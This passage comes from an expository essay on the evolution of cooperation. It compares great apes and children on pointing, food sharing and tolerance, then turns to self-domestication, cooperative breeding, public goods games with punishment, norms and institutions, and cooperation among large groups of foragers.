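*Face to face interactions in chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) and human (Homo sapiens) mother–infant dyads* (2023), by contrast, reports that Western urban mothers and their one-year-olds looked into each other's eyes about 1.9 times a minute, compared with 0.4 times for chimpanzees in zoos. *Great ape infants' face touching and its role in social engagement* (Felicio and Bard, 2025) explains that Western middle-class parents rely on looks and talk at a distance, while parents in many rural and small-scale communities communicate more by touch. Counting glances will therefore underestimate social engagement in some humans as well as some apes.

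These studies are good evidence that a smile or a glance does not require a uniquely human mind. But they do not show that apes have joint attention as Tomasello defines it, because his definition requires mutual knowledge, and an ape can engage with a partner about an object without it.

### Pointing for someone else's benefit

In the standard test of whether an animal understands pointing, a person hides food in one of two buckets and then points to the one with the food. Human infants usually choose that bucket, but apes often look at it and then fail to choose it. Tomasello argues that the ape sees where the finger is directed but does not ask why the person is pointing there. In most studies where apes succeed, the finger is within 10 centimeters of the bucket, so pointing looks much like reaching. When the distance is 20 centimeters or more, all the great ape species do poorly.

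Sauciuc and Persson report that apes with long experience of people are better at following a point, and that other apes can learn to do so after about a dozen exposures. A Western one-year-old has already watched adults point at things for a year before being tested. Apes without that experience may fail for lack of practice, so the test may partly measure upbringing.

Captive apes point, usually by pushing a hand through the mesh toward food they want a person to fetch. Human infants also point at things they don't want, such as a passing dog, just so that someone else will look. Psychologists call this declarative pointing. Tomasello and Carpenter watched three young human-raised chimpanzees at length and tried to elicit declarative pointing in experiments, but never saw it. A Japanese team also found none in three young chimpanzees raised by their mothers.

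In one experiment, infants asked for a toy horse and the adult handed it over while saying something like "Oh, you want the cow?" The infants were still dissatisfied and often pointed again, apparently because they wanted the adult to know what they meant. Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes*, describes another experiment, in which chimpanzees and children could point out a hidden tool to a person. The chimpanzees pointed reliably only if the person would use the tool to get food for them, while the children pointed regardless of who benefited.

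Sauciuc and Persson reply that researchers have to infer the motive for pointing from the situation, because the gesture looks the same whatever the motive. They add that people in some cultures rarely point with the hand. They also describe wild chimpanzees and bonobos that give alarm calls more often when their companions haven't noticed a danger. This looks like informing others for the others' benefit, and Tomasello accepts it as a rare exception. The evidence that apes never point merely to share interest is consistent but limited, since much of it comes from six young chimpanzees.

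### Dividing the spoils

Hamann and colleagues had pairs of children and pairs of chimpanzees work together for food, and arranged for one partner to get most of it. Tomasello reports that the children who got more handed over enough to make the shares equal, and that the chimpanzees did not. Chimpanzees also shared no more after working together than when an experimenter had simply released the food. But they shared so little in either case that any effect of teamwork would have been hard to see, and the apparatus did not let them sit close together, as they do when sharing meat in the wild.

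John, Duguid and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment that was closer to a real hunt, reported in *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*. They tested 13 chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary in eight groups of three. Half a watermelon or papaya lay on a platform that two chimpanzees could draw in by pulling opposite ends of a rope. Whichever of the two reached the fruit first became its owner, the other was the helper, and the third was a bystander. If owners reward help, helpers should have eaten more than bystanders.

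Owners did not give more fruit to helpers than to bystanders. They spent about 83 percent of each trial eating, and what the others got depended mainly on how close they were when the owner seized the fruit. Helpers did beg for longer than bystanders, as if they expected more. Those who begged longer also tended to eat more, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

This helps explain why chimpanzees in the Taï Forest that join a hunt get more meat than those that only watch. The hunters may get more because they are nearer the carcass and beg more insistently, without anyone rewarding their effort. A later study at Taï found that hunters still got more meat even though bystanders begged about as much, which counts against begging as the explanation, but the study did not measure distance from the carcass.

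Sauciuc and Persson think that begging distorts the laboratory results too. Chimpanzees beg mostly from animals they are close to, so a pair chosen by an experimenter may beg little and therefore share little. John and colleagues reduced this problem by asking caretakers which chimpanzees tolerated one another. Even so, the chimpanzees that had the food treated helpers and bystanders alike. According to Tomasello, children in a comparable experiment, by contrast, gave more to partners who had worked than to free riders.

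Children are less generous in other circumstances. Sauciuc and Persson describe a study in which three- and five-year-olds from seven cultures divided a handful of treats or other items with an experimenter. In four of the cultures, the most common choice was to keep everything. In an older study in Illinois, young children with ten pieces of a favorite food gave a friend an average of 1.4. These findings do not contradict Hamann's, because the children had been given what they divided, while Hamann's pairs had earned their food together. A study of joint activities among three- and six-year-olds in rural Mexico and urban Canada is harder to reconcile with Tomasello's view. When one child showed a need for something, the others helped less than 9 percent of the time.

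### Which apes and which children

Nearly all of these apes lived in zoos or sanctuaries, and many had been orphaned by the bushmeat trade. It is unclear how this affects the results, because captive apes have missed much of a normal social life but have had more contact with people, who set the tasks. In the tug-of-war experiment, orphaned and mother-reared bonobos tried to restart the game equally often, but only three of the adults were mother-reared. Results can also vary between groups at the same sanctuary. Sauciuc and Persson cite an experiment in which three such groups differed considerably in how much they pressed a button that gave juice to other chimpanzees but not to the one pressing.

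Experimenters also usually choose the partners. In a 94-session study where chimpanzees could choose their own, they competed more at first but later cooperated almost constantly, so a short experiment with assigned partners would have shown only the competition.

The children are an equally narrow sample. Heesen and colleagues point out that research on how joint commitment develops in children has used only Western samples. In comparisons with apes, the children also usually have a partner of their own species and get instructions in a language they are learning. These differences do not always favor the children. Tomasello describes bonobos that tried to restart games with people but not with each other, perhaps because people are more capable and willing partners.

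Field observers have seen behavior that no laboratory has reproduced. Musgrave, in *Collaboration in Great Apes*, describes chimpanzees crossing a village road at Bossou in Guinea. One male stands in the middle and scans for danger while the others hurry across, and another brings up the rear. This apparent division of roles is open to the same doubt as the roles in the Taï monkey hunts. Field studies observe animals living more naturally, and experiments have better controls, so neither can replace the other.

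### From toddlers to civilization

A well-run experiment of this kind can show that the apes and children it tested behave differently in the same task. Even if larger samples confirmed all the differences, it would not follow that they explain cities and armies. Adults build those, and behavior seen at age two has to last through years of learning before it affects how adults treat strangers.

That learning strongly affects how much people share. Sauciuc and Persson cite a study of up to eight societies in which children and adults chose between two rewards for themselves and one reward each for themselves and another person. Four-year-olds were mostly selfish. By about ten, children chose much as the adults around them did, and the adults' rate of sharing ranged from 20 to 78 percent across societies. A disposition that all human toddlers have cannot explain such a wide range. It could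 still be what enables children to learn their society's norms, but none of the experiments with apes tests that.

Like Harari's contest between a thousand humans and a thousand chimpanzees, these experiments do not isolate cooperation. Keeping track of what a partner knows about one's own knowledge takes memory and attention, so an ape might fail to understand a knowing look because of the general limits on information processing that Cantlon and Piantadosi emphasize, or it might understand the look and not care.

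Musgrave sees a central problem for the field in telling whether apes that don't cooperate are unable or unwilling to. According to Sauciuc and Persson, chimpanzees that could get food either alone or with a partner often preferred to work alone when each option gave them two pieces of banana, but switched overwhelmingly to the joint task when it gave them three. They were therefore already able to cooperate when they chose to work alone. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo hand one another termite-fishing tools more often than those at Gombe in Tanzania, although chimpanzees at both sites ask for tools in much the same way. Musgrave suggests that the Goualougo chimpanzees are more willing to give, perhaps because their tools are more complicated to make and use.

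## Whether human cooperativeness comes from cognition or from temperament

Just as apes might be either unable or unwilling to cooperate, humans might cooperate because of their cognition or because of their temperament. The cognitive explanation is that they can represent a joint plan, including a partner's role in it, and keep track of who has been reliable. The temperamental explanation is that they are less aggressive than other apes, more tolerant of company and more inclined to help. The explanations differ in what they predict for a chimpanzee with a human temperament but a chimpanzee's cognition. It should cooperate nearly as well as a child if temperament explains human cooperation, but if cognition does, it should still leave its raisins for the bananas without first signaling to its partner.

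Few researchers hold either explanation alone. Tomasello, whose theory is usually taken as the cognitive one, also credits humans with special motives, such as sympathy, fairness and a sense of obligation. He describes an experiment in which young children's pupils widened, a sign of arousal, when they saw an adult who needed help. Their pupils went back to normal whether they helped the adult themselves or watched someone else do it. Chimpanzees were more satisfied when they did the helping. In another experiment, a partner reached for a tool that the onlooker knew was broken. Three-year-olds fetched the tool that worked, while chimpanzees fetched the broken one. Tomasello thinks that chimpanzees help in order to make friends, whereas children want the other person's need met. The pupil experiment is fairly direct evidence about motives, but the tool experiment is less direct, because an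 ape that failed to work out its partner's goal would make the same choice.

### Tolerance in chimpanzees and bonobos

One way to separate the effects of cognition and temperament is to test the same animal with different partners. Melis, Hare and Tomasello (2006), in *Engineering cooperation in chimpanzees*, compared pairs of captive chimpanzees that shared food readily with pairs that did not. Both partners had to pull ropes at the same time to get food. The pairs that shared readily could do this spontaneously, and the others were unlikely to. Chimpanzees that had already succeeded presumably still understood the ropes when they got a less tolerant partner, but they stopped cooperating, even when the food came in separate portions that left less to fight over.

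Chimpanzees that tolerate one another can be quite sophisticated partners. Hare, Melis and colleagues report in *Tolerance Allows Bonobos to Outperform Chimpanzees on a Cooperative Task* (2007) that chimpanzees from tolerant pairs fetched a partner when they needed one and preferred the more skillful of two. Suchak, Eppley and colleagues found in *Ape duos and trios* (2014) that eleven untrained chimpanzees that could choose their own partners pulled in a baited tray 3,565 times, working in twos and threes.

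So intolerance hides some of what chimpanzees can do, but it does not explain all their failures. Even the chimpanzees that left their raisins for bananas, which got along well, did much worse once they could not see each other.

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and in the wild they share food even with members of neighboring groups. In 2007, however, only chimpanzees were known to hunt cooperatively. Hare and colleagues therefore predicted that chimpanzees would cooperate better if cooperation depends on the skill that hunting demands, and that bonobos would do better if it depends on tolerance.

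Researchers first gave pairs of bonobos and pairs of chimpanzees food that they could get without cooperating. Both partners got some of it in an average of 4.4 of six trials for bonobos and 2.8 for chimpanzees. The pairs then had to pull both ends of a rope together to bring in a platform of food. When the food lay in two dishes far apart, the two species did equally well. When it lay in one dish, where a single animal could seize it, the bonobos cooperated more, even though the chimpanzees came from the most tolerant pairs in their group and most had far more practice. After pairs succeeded with the single dish, no bonobo took more than 68 percent of the food, but one chimpanzee took at least 93 percent, which left its partner little reason to pull again.

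Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, repeated the two main experiments at Leipzig Zoo. The difference in tolerance did not replicate. After allowing for age, sex and kinship, they found no evidence across 100 pairs that bonobos fed together more than chimpanzees, though the simpler test used in 2007 gave a marginal difference when the food was in one place. Of the 62 pairs that went on to the rope task, 9 were bonobos and 53 were chimpanzees, and the bonobos again cooperated more when one animal could take all the food. In both species, pairs that had fed together more often were also more likely to cooperate.

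Tolerance therefore still predicts which pairs cooperate, but no longer explains why bonobos cooperate more than chimpanzees. Nolte and colleagues suggest that bonobos may pay more attention to a partner's face and eyes and so better understand the partner's intentions. That explanation is partly cognitive, and they acknowledge nobody has tested it directly.

The replication's 62 pairs came from only seven bonobos and eleven chimpanzees, in one group of each species. Zoo rules prevented tests of adult male bonobos with adult females. This should have made the bonobos look more tolerant than they are, so it is more surprising that the replication found no difference between the species. But the apes were sharing a few slices of banana, whereas some of the 2007 trials offered half a kilogram of fruit, and chimpanzees may become less tolerant when more food is at stake. Earlier comparisons of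 the two species also conflict. Nolte and colleagues counted four studies that found bonobos more cooperative or generous, four that found chimpanzees more tolerant or generous, and three that found that neither species helped.

### Self-domestication

Hare and colleagues drew on foxes for the idea that tolerance comes first. Foxes bred for low fear and aggression toward people were better than other foxes at using human gestures to find food, although nobody had selected them for that skill. Human ancestors may have changed in a similar way. Greater tolerance would have let them use their existing mental abilities in new social situations, and natural selection could then have improved those abilities. The self-domestication hypothesis holds that humans became tamer in this way, without a breeder.

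The primatologist Richard Wrangham refines the hypothesis by distinguishing reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or provocation, from proactive aggression, which is planned. The distinction is necessary because humans fight wars, and so are not simply a less aggressive species. According to *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, humans resemble chimpanzees in being prone to planned aggression, but are closer to bonobos in how seldom they lash out. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that both kinds involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them, so selection can reduce one without reducing the other.

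In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) reports that *Homo sapiens* fossils show the four changes by which archaeologists recognize domesticated animals: smaller bodies, shorter faces with smaller teeth, smaller differences between the sexes, and smaller brains. However, the brain shrank only around the end of the last ice age, and researchers dispute what that means. The earliest known skulls of the *Homo sapiens* lineage, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have short faces, small teeth and reduced brow ridges. Wrangham adds that aggressive conflict within groups is 100 to 1,000 times less frequent among humans than among wild chimpanzees or bonobos.

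The genetic evidence concerns the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that help form both the face and the glands involved in aggression. If selection for tameness slows these cells down, flatter faces could be a side effect. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* reports that a gene called *BAZ1B* is less active in *Homo sapiens* than in Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct relatives, and that this slows the formation and movement of neural crest cells. Zug and Uller (2022), in *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits*, consider such changes compatible with self-domestication, but say that nobody yet knows how reduced activity in genes of this kind affected the human brain. Reduced activity usually impairs thinking in medical disorders, whereas human thinking improved as the species evolved, so the genes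 are better evidence about faces than about temperament.

Some biologists doubt that domestication produces a consistent set of traits. Even *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial*, which defends human self-domestication, accepts that many domesticated species lack some of these traits. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, points out that human skulls kept becoming less robust through the last ice age and into the past 12,000 years, so an explanation that depends on one early event, such as the origin of language, cannot be complete. McCall thinks changes in population density altered how intensely men competed for mates.

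Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, offer a rival explanation for human peacefulness. They argue that human social evolution looks more like that of other social mammals than like domestication, and that selection favored control over the emotions. A man who feels the urge to hit someone and restrains himself looks just as peaceful as a man who never feels it. Wrangham objects that a dominant male with excellent self-control would still profit from attacking his challengers. This is a good reason to doubt that self-control made aggression unprofitable. But once something else had made it unprofitable, people could have adapted by developing better self-control. "Temperament" would then be partly cognition, since self-control depends partly on the brain's capacity to inhibit impulses.

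Wrangham's own theory also relies on cognition. He rejects most of nine explanations for the decline in reactive aggression because they do not account for what stopped a strong, violent man from taking what he wanted. In Tomasello's account, selfish individuals went hungry because nobody chose them as foraging partners. Wrangham replies that a bully could have let the others forage and then taken their food, much as male lions feed on prey that females have killed. Since only a coalition could stop such a man, Wrangham proposes that weaker men planned together to kill bullies, as people have done in hunter-gatherer societies on every inhabited continent. Such planning takes language and shared intentions. Chimpanzees also kill in groups, but they cannot tell one another whom they want dead or arrange a time and place.

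On this theory, humans became tame because they could already plan together, which reverses the order Hare and colleagues propose. It also conflicts with Henrich and Muthukrishna's view that greater sociality came first and made language possible. Wrangham acknowledges that the date when language emerged is speculative and that researchers have little data on how often such killings happened. Tolerance and planning could also have developed together, with each small gain in one making the other more useful.

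### Raising children together

Hrdy's idea that human infants evolved to win over helpers is part of the cooperative breeding hypothesis. In cooperative breeding, group members other than the parents help to raise the young. Hrdy and Burkart explain in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (2020) that humans and a family of small American monkeys, the marmosets and tamarins, are the only primates in which such helpers regularly provide much of the food and care. These monkeys usually have twins and become pregnant again almost immediately, so the mother needs others to carry and feed her infants. Hrdy and Burkart think human ancestors were relying on helpers by about two million years ago.

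An infant with several part-time carers has to keep them interested, whereas a newborn chimpanzee is always in its mother's arms and has little need to attract anyone else. Young marmosets babble, and adults are more likely to approach those that do. In one experiment, researchers separated marmoset twins from their parents for 40 minutes a day and answered the twins' calls with recorded parental calls, replying more consistently to one twin than the other. The twin that got more consistent replies developed adult-sounding calls faster.

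The cooperative breeding hypothesis implies that species that share more infant care should also be more helpful in general. In 2014, Judith Burkart and others tested 15 primate species with an apparatus that let an animal deliver food to its group without getting any itself. The best predictor of how often a species did this was how much care its infants got from anyone other than the mother. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* (Horn, Scheer and colleagues, 2016) calls this the most convincing evidence for the hypothesis, but notes that the only cooperative breeders in the sample, apart from humans, all belonged to the marmoset family. The comparison therefore contains just two independent origins of cooperative breeding, and marmosets and humans might have become helpful for unrelated reasons.

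Horn and colleagues looked for a third case in magpies that breed cooperatively. A magpie that landed on a perch tipped a seesaw, which brought food within reach of the others but not of itself. By the last sessions, the birds delivered food in at least 96 percent of trials, without waiting for another bird to show interest. Ravens and jackdaws, which do not breed cooperatively, had not done this in earlier experiments. But the study had only nine magpies, and five of them made nearly all the deliveries.

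Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, doubt that marmosets are as generous as these tests suggest. In the wild, adults in the marmoset family rarely give food to other adults. They mostly let begging youngsters take food from them, and often resist even that. The experiments may measure behavior that is very rare in the wild.

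They also question the link to human intelligence. Helpers save a mother energy, but she could spend it on more offspring instead of bigger-brained ones. Marmosets and tamarins, for example, breed cooperatively and have the highest reproductive output of any primates, but their brains are small for their size. Their ancestors split from those of their closest independently breeding relatives 20 to 22 million years ago, whereas humans and chimpanzees separated only about six million years ago. Cooperative breeding might have begun some time after the first split, but lack of time is still unlikely to explain the small brains.

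In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) restate the hypothesis as a claim about the order of events. Larger brains take longer to mature, so a species whose brain keeps growing reproduces more and more slowly and may eventually have too few young to sustain itself. Helpers removed that limit by letting mothers give birth more often. They reject the rival idea that human babies first evolved to be born early so that their brains could start learning sooner. In a study of 1.2 million Danish children, those born prematurely had lower school grades at 15 or 16, even after the researchers allowed for illness and family background.

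The restatement addresses part of Thornton and colleagues' objection, because helpers now only have to help supply the energy large brains need, while something else has to make those brains useful. One candidate is cooperation itself, since Burkart and colleagues write that stronger cognition, once it existed, extended what people could achieve together.

### Intelligence and repeated games

The most direct evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate comes from economic experiments. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, split people into high and low scorers on an intelligence test and had each group play repeated games among themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both groups cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the high scorers cooperated more and the low scorers less.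 The researchers also grouped people by two personality traits, agreeableness and conscientiousness, but these affected cooperation only temporarily.

Intelligence made a difference when players had to weigh an immediate gain against a later loss. Skyrms's version of the game shows why. Let *d* be the chance that each round leads to another. Cooperating with a retaliator earns 3 per round for as long as the game lasts, while cheating one earns 4 once and 2 in each later round. Cooperation therefore pays only if

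3 / (1 − *d*) > 4 + 2*d* / (1 − *d*),

which is true when *d* is greater than one half. A player who thinks only about the current round will cheat even when cooperating would earn more over the whole game. When the experimenters made further rounds less likely, the high scorers no longer cooperated more than the low scorers. This suggests that they had been cooperating because they saw that it paid, and not because they were kinder.

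Temperament may still matter a great deal. The players entered their choices on computers, where no one could seize another player's winnings, and they were all far more tolerant than chimpanzees are. Melis and colleagues' chimpanzees had broadly similar minds but differed greatly in tolerance, so tolerance decided which pairs succeeded. In the economic experiments, intelligence made the lasting difference because everyone was tolerant enough to take part but test scores varied. Each experiment could detect only the effect of the trait that varied among its subjects, so neither can show which trait did more to separate humans from other apes.

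### Gentle species that did not become dominant

A gentle temperament does not seem to be enough, because marmosets and bonobos have one but have not gained the kind of power that humans have. Marmosets tolerate one another, share infant care and, at least in captivity, give food to others without being asked. Bonobos share food with neighboring groups and do not make deadly raids on them. But marmosets are small monkeys that live in trees, and bonobos live only in the forests south of the Congo River.

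Bonobos are an imperfect counterexample to the temperamental explanation. By Wrangham's figures, aggressive conflict within groups is at least 100 times as common among bonobos as among humans, so defenders of that explanation could say that bonobos never became tame enough. They would have more trouble saying this of marmosets, which have much smaller brains than apes. Hrdy and Burkart ask what would happen if infants with the far more powerful minds of apes faced the same challenges as marmoset twins. Their account of human evolution therefore depends on an ape's intelligence as well as shared care.

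No living animal has a human mind and a chimpanzee's temper, but Neanderthals may have come closer than any other species. McCall notes that they had brains almost the same size as those of modern humans, made similar stone tools for much of the period, and also made beads. But their faces stayed heavy, and if heavy faces indicate a short temper, their disappearance might suggest that intelligence without gentleness was not enough for survival. This is weak evidence, because the link between faces and temperament is disputed and Neanderthals could have died out for many other reasons.

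If cooperation needs both traits, there may be no way to divide the credit between them. Suppose a joint task succeeds only if the partners tolerate each other and understand the plan. To use invented numbers, say that for some ancestral ape the chance of the first is 20 percent and the chance of the second is an independent 30 percent, so the task succeeds 6 percent of the time. Raising only tolerance to 90 percent increases this to 27 percent, raising only understanding to 90 percent increases it to 18 percent, and raising both increases it to 81 percent. Of the total gain of 75 percentage points, tolerance alone accounts for 21, understanding alone accounts for 12, and the other 42 come only from raising both.

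Cooperation and intelligence, then, overlap as explanations of human dominance, because intelligence is part of what allows humans to work together. Proof that humans prevailed by cooperating would not show that intelligence mattered little. The example even suggests that tolerance makes intelligence more valuable, since the same improvement in understanding adds 12 points for the intolerant ape and 54 for the tolerant one. A species that gets along well may therefore have more to gain from becoming cleverer, though people tend to conclude nearly the opposite from the cooperative account.

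## Games, fieldwork and models on cooperation among strangers

Tolerance and an understanding of joint plans help explain how two partners work together, but not why people pay taxes or fight in armies alongside thousands of others they will never meet. Biologists usually explain cooperation among animals by kinship, repeated dealings or reputation, and each of these weakens as groups grow.

For kinship, biologists use Hamilton's rule, named after W. D. Hamilton. Natural selection favors helping another individual if

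*r* × *B* > *C*,

where *B* and *C* are again the benefit and cost of helping, counted in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, gives *r* as 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for cousins. Suppose a helpful act costs the helper one offspring on average. It must then bring a sibling more than two extra offspring, or a cousin more than eight. For two people no more alike genetically than any random pair, *r* is zero and no benefit is large enough. Even small camps of foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, are not simply families. Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2021), in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, cite a study of 32 forager societies in which most members of a residential group were unrelated.

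Repeated dealings sustain cooperation well in pairs, because the victim of a cheat can retaliate by refusing to cooperate. In a larger group, as *When Punishment Pays* explains, a member who stops contributing in order to hurt one free rider also hurts everyone who contributed. Boyd and Richerson (2021), in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, add that people who cooperate only if others do must tolerate very little defection, or free riders will gain, so a few honest mistakes can end the cooperation. If each person accidentally fails to contribute 1 percent of the time, a pair gets through a round without a lapse 98 percent of the time, but a group of a hundred does so only 37 percent of the time.

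Reputation lets people shun a cheat they have never dealt with, but they have to keep track of who did what. For everyone to know everyone else's record, a camp of 30 people must form 870 opinions in total, and a town of 1,000 people 999,000.

### Paying to punish free riders

Punishment avoids the trouble with retaliation, because people can aim it at free riders alone. Fehr and Gächter added it to their public goods game by letting players pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round. Without this option, most players gave nothing by the last round, but with it, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of what players had. Contributions were highest in groups that stayed together for all ten rounds, where 82.5 percent of players gave everything in the last round. Players also paid to punish when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, even though a punisher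 then had little to gain if a free rider behaved better later. Fehr and Gächter suggest that anger at free riders motivates this punishment.

A selfish player would leave the punishing to others, because the punisher bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit, including people who contribute but never punish. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Boyd and Richerson imagine one warrior in an army of 300 hanging back from battle. His absence hardly affects the chance of victory, but whoever confronts him takes a personal risk. They cite an estimate that in war the problem begins at about three dozen fighters. Self-interested punishment can work in larger groups when contributing requires less sacrifice.

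Many people punish free riders anyway. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, found that even people who tend to free ride on contributions do not leave the punishing to others. Punishment also depends on group size. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, researchers first tried groups of five, which rarely punished because most contained no free rider. They then switched to groups of ten, which nearly always had some, and made each fine so mild that several members had to punish a free rider together to deter them.

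Punishment also destroys wealth, since both the punisher and the target lose money. Experiments had long given conflicting results on whether the extra contributions make up for this loss, partly because each varied only one or two features. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. They tested 360 combinations on 7,100 people.

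On average, the chance to punish raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where a group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes everything. In a second set of experiments, which repeated each combination 8 to 12 times, the average fall was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and could have been due to chance. But the effect varied greatly between settings. In one, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81. The best predictor of its effect was whether players could communicate. Punishment therefore makes people contribute more, as Fehr and Gächter found, but it does not necessarily make groups better off. This is a difficulty for any theory that punishment spread because it helped groups prosper.

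### Paying the punishers

Rewarding people for punishing, an obvious solution to the second-order problem, reduced sharing in a game described in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025). One player received $20 and either kept it all or split it evenly with a second player. A third player could then take money from the first. Without a punisher, the second player could expect $5.84, so about 58 percent of first players shared. An unpaid punisher made almost no difference, but when the punisher got a bonus for punishing, only about 49 percent shared.

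In a repeated version, paid punishers fined selfish players 72 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for unpaid ones. They also fined 23 percent of players who had shared, compared with 8 percent for unpaid punishers. Sharing fell in the first round with paid punishers, before they had fined anyone, so fear learned from unfair fines does not explain the drop. In another version, the computer fined every selfish player and no generous one, and after eight rounds players with a paid punisher still shared less. Payment reduced sharing much less when the rules allowed fines only for selfishness.

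Alam and Rai conclude that punishment works partly as a message. Someone fined by a punisher who gains nothing takes the fine to mean that selfishness is wrong, whereas someone fined by a punisher who profits may think the punisher only wanted the money. People did not foresee this when they were second players and could choose, as 42.5 percent asked for a paid punisher, only 24.5 percent asked for an unpaid one, and the rest chose none.

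However, the fines in these games were too small to make sharing profitable. With a $10 fine and the punishment rates from the repeated game, a player facing a paid punisher could expect $12.80 from keeping the money and $7.70 from sharing it. Players who shared must have had reasons other than money, and the bonus weakened those reasons. This is good evidence against paying police by the arrest, at least in the United States, where all the participants lived. It is much weaker evidence about judges on a fixed salary, or about penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

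### Norms that people internalize

People who have internalized a norm follow it because they feel they should, so they need less watching. Training in norms can start in infancy. According to Glowacki and Lew-Levy, San parents in the Kalahari encourage eight-month-old babies who give things to others, and Inuit parents describe bad behavior to their children and ask them how to put it right. In small-scale societies, adults who break norms usually face gossip, criticism or avoidance, and severe punishment is rare. These mild sanctions demand little of the punisher, which makes the second-order problem of getting people to punish easier to solve.

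If people learn how to treat strangers, their treatment of strangers should vary with the society they grew up in. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, tested this in 15 populations with three experiments on fairness and punishment. People were fairer to strangers in populations that bought more of their food instead of producing it. Followers of world religions also tended to be fairer, and people in larger communities punished unfairness more. McElreath, an anthropologist on the team, explained the effect of size by comparing a small Kansas town, where everyone knows everyone else, with New York City, where residents need something other than reputation to keep one another honest.

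These are correlations, so fair-minded people may simply have found it easier to set up markets. Another explanation, from Powers and colleagues, is that even self-interested people would behave differently in different economies. Someone who trades every day learns that a reputation for honesty is worth money, and may bring the habit of honesty to a game where it earns nothing.

Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2022), in *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, had 320 people in southern Spain play a single anonymous round of a public goods game, in which each €1 spent on punishment cost the target €3. Some groups were all Gitano (Spanish Roma), some were all non-Gitano, and some had two of each. Players in all-Gitano groups did not punish Gitano free riders, but in mixed groups both Gitanos and non-Gitanos punished them harshly. Espín and colleagues think that Gitanos were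 protecting their group's identity in front of outsiders, while non-Gitanos were enforcing a norm that everyone should cooperate. The results make punishment harder to explain by self-interest, because with only one round, nobody could gain from a target's later behavior.

Small stakes, a common objection to such games, cannot explain all the generosity, because experimenters have sometimes offered players as much as three months' income. Powers and colleagues object more persuasively that players often become more selfish as they gain experience, so some early generosity may be a mistake. Even with larger stakes, researchers cannot tell from a generous choice whether natural selection favored generosity toward strangers or the player's parents taught it, because every adult player has spent decades learning local norms.

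### Rules that change the payoffs

Institutions can make it in people's interest to cooperate even when they have no wish to be fair. Powers and colleagues give the example of the Law Merchant, a system of private courts for long-distance traders in medieval Europe. Before dealing with a stranger, a merchant could pay the court to find out whether anyone had an unresolved complaint against that person. The rules made it worthwhile for merchants to buy this information and for victims to report cheats. A merchant who cheated once would therefore lose later business with people who had never met the victim. The courts could not use force, and merchants did not all have to remember each other's records. Credit agencies and online auction sites now do much the same.

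Some institutions have no punishers. Boyd and Richerson describe the legal system of the Yurok, Hupa and Karok, three neighboring peoples in northern California. Every injury, from an insult to a theft, had a price, and only individuals could claim payment or owe it. Punishing someone was an offense that required payment. The injured person shunned the offender. This inconvenienced both sides' friends and relatives, who pressed the two to settle with the help of a mediator. Among the nearby Nomlaki, older men went along with war parties to urge a settlement, and both sides brought valuables to pay for it. Each death raised the amount owed, so warriors had a reason to stop fighting early.

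The Northern Californians lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, so people did not need farms or a state to create rules of this kind. But self-interest alone may not sustain such rules. The Law Merchant needed courts that kept honest records, and the Northern Californian system needed people to accept a settlement without reopening the quarrel. Someone still has to watch the people who run an institution, which is another second-order problem.

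### Foragers who cooperated by the hundred

According to the mismatch hypothesis, people now help strangers because their instincts evolved in bands of 20 or 30 relatives and acquaintances, where helping usually benefited the helper, and have not adapted to the much larger groups that farming made possible. Boyd and Richerson reject this because they find that foragers also cooperated in large groups.

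Much of their evidence comes from hunting. Arctic foragers used drivelines, rows of stone piles or fences up to 50 kilometers long, to steer migrating caribou toward waiting hunters. In 1771 a traveler saw between 350 and 600 people using one near the Coppermine River in Canada. At the Olsen-Chubbuck site in Colorado, hunters drove about 200 bison into a ravine some 8,500 years ago. They took roughly 57,000 pounds of meat, from which archaeologists estimate that about 150 people were involved.

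Fishing could take as much labor. The Yurok built a weir across the Klamath River every spring to catch salmon. Several hundred men cut the timber and about 70 built the weir, which they took down after ten days so the fish could continue upstream. On the island of Mer, off Australia, carrying the stone for a typical 300-meter fish trap took about 4,300 trips. The builders got little from the trap until it was finished, because fish could escape through any gap.

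Foragers also fought in large groups. Iñupiaq elders in Alaska described a raid in which 350 to 400 men attacked a village of about 600 people. The region's territorial groups averaged 470 men, women and children, so the raiders probably came from several allied groups.

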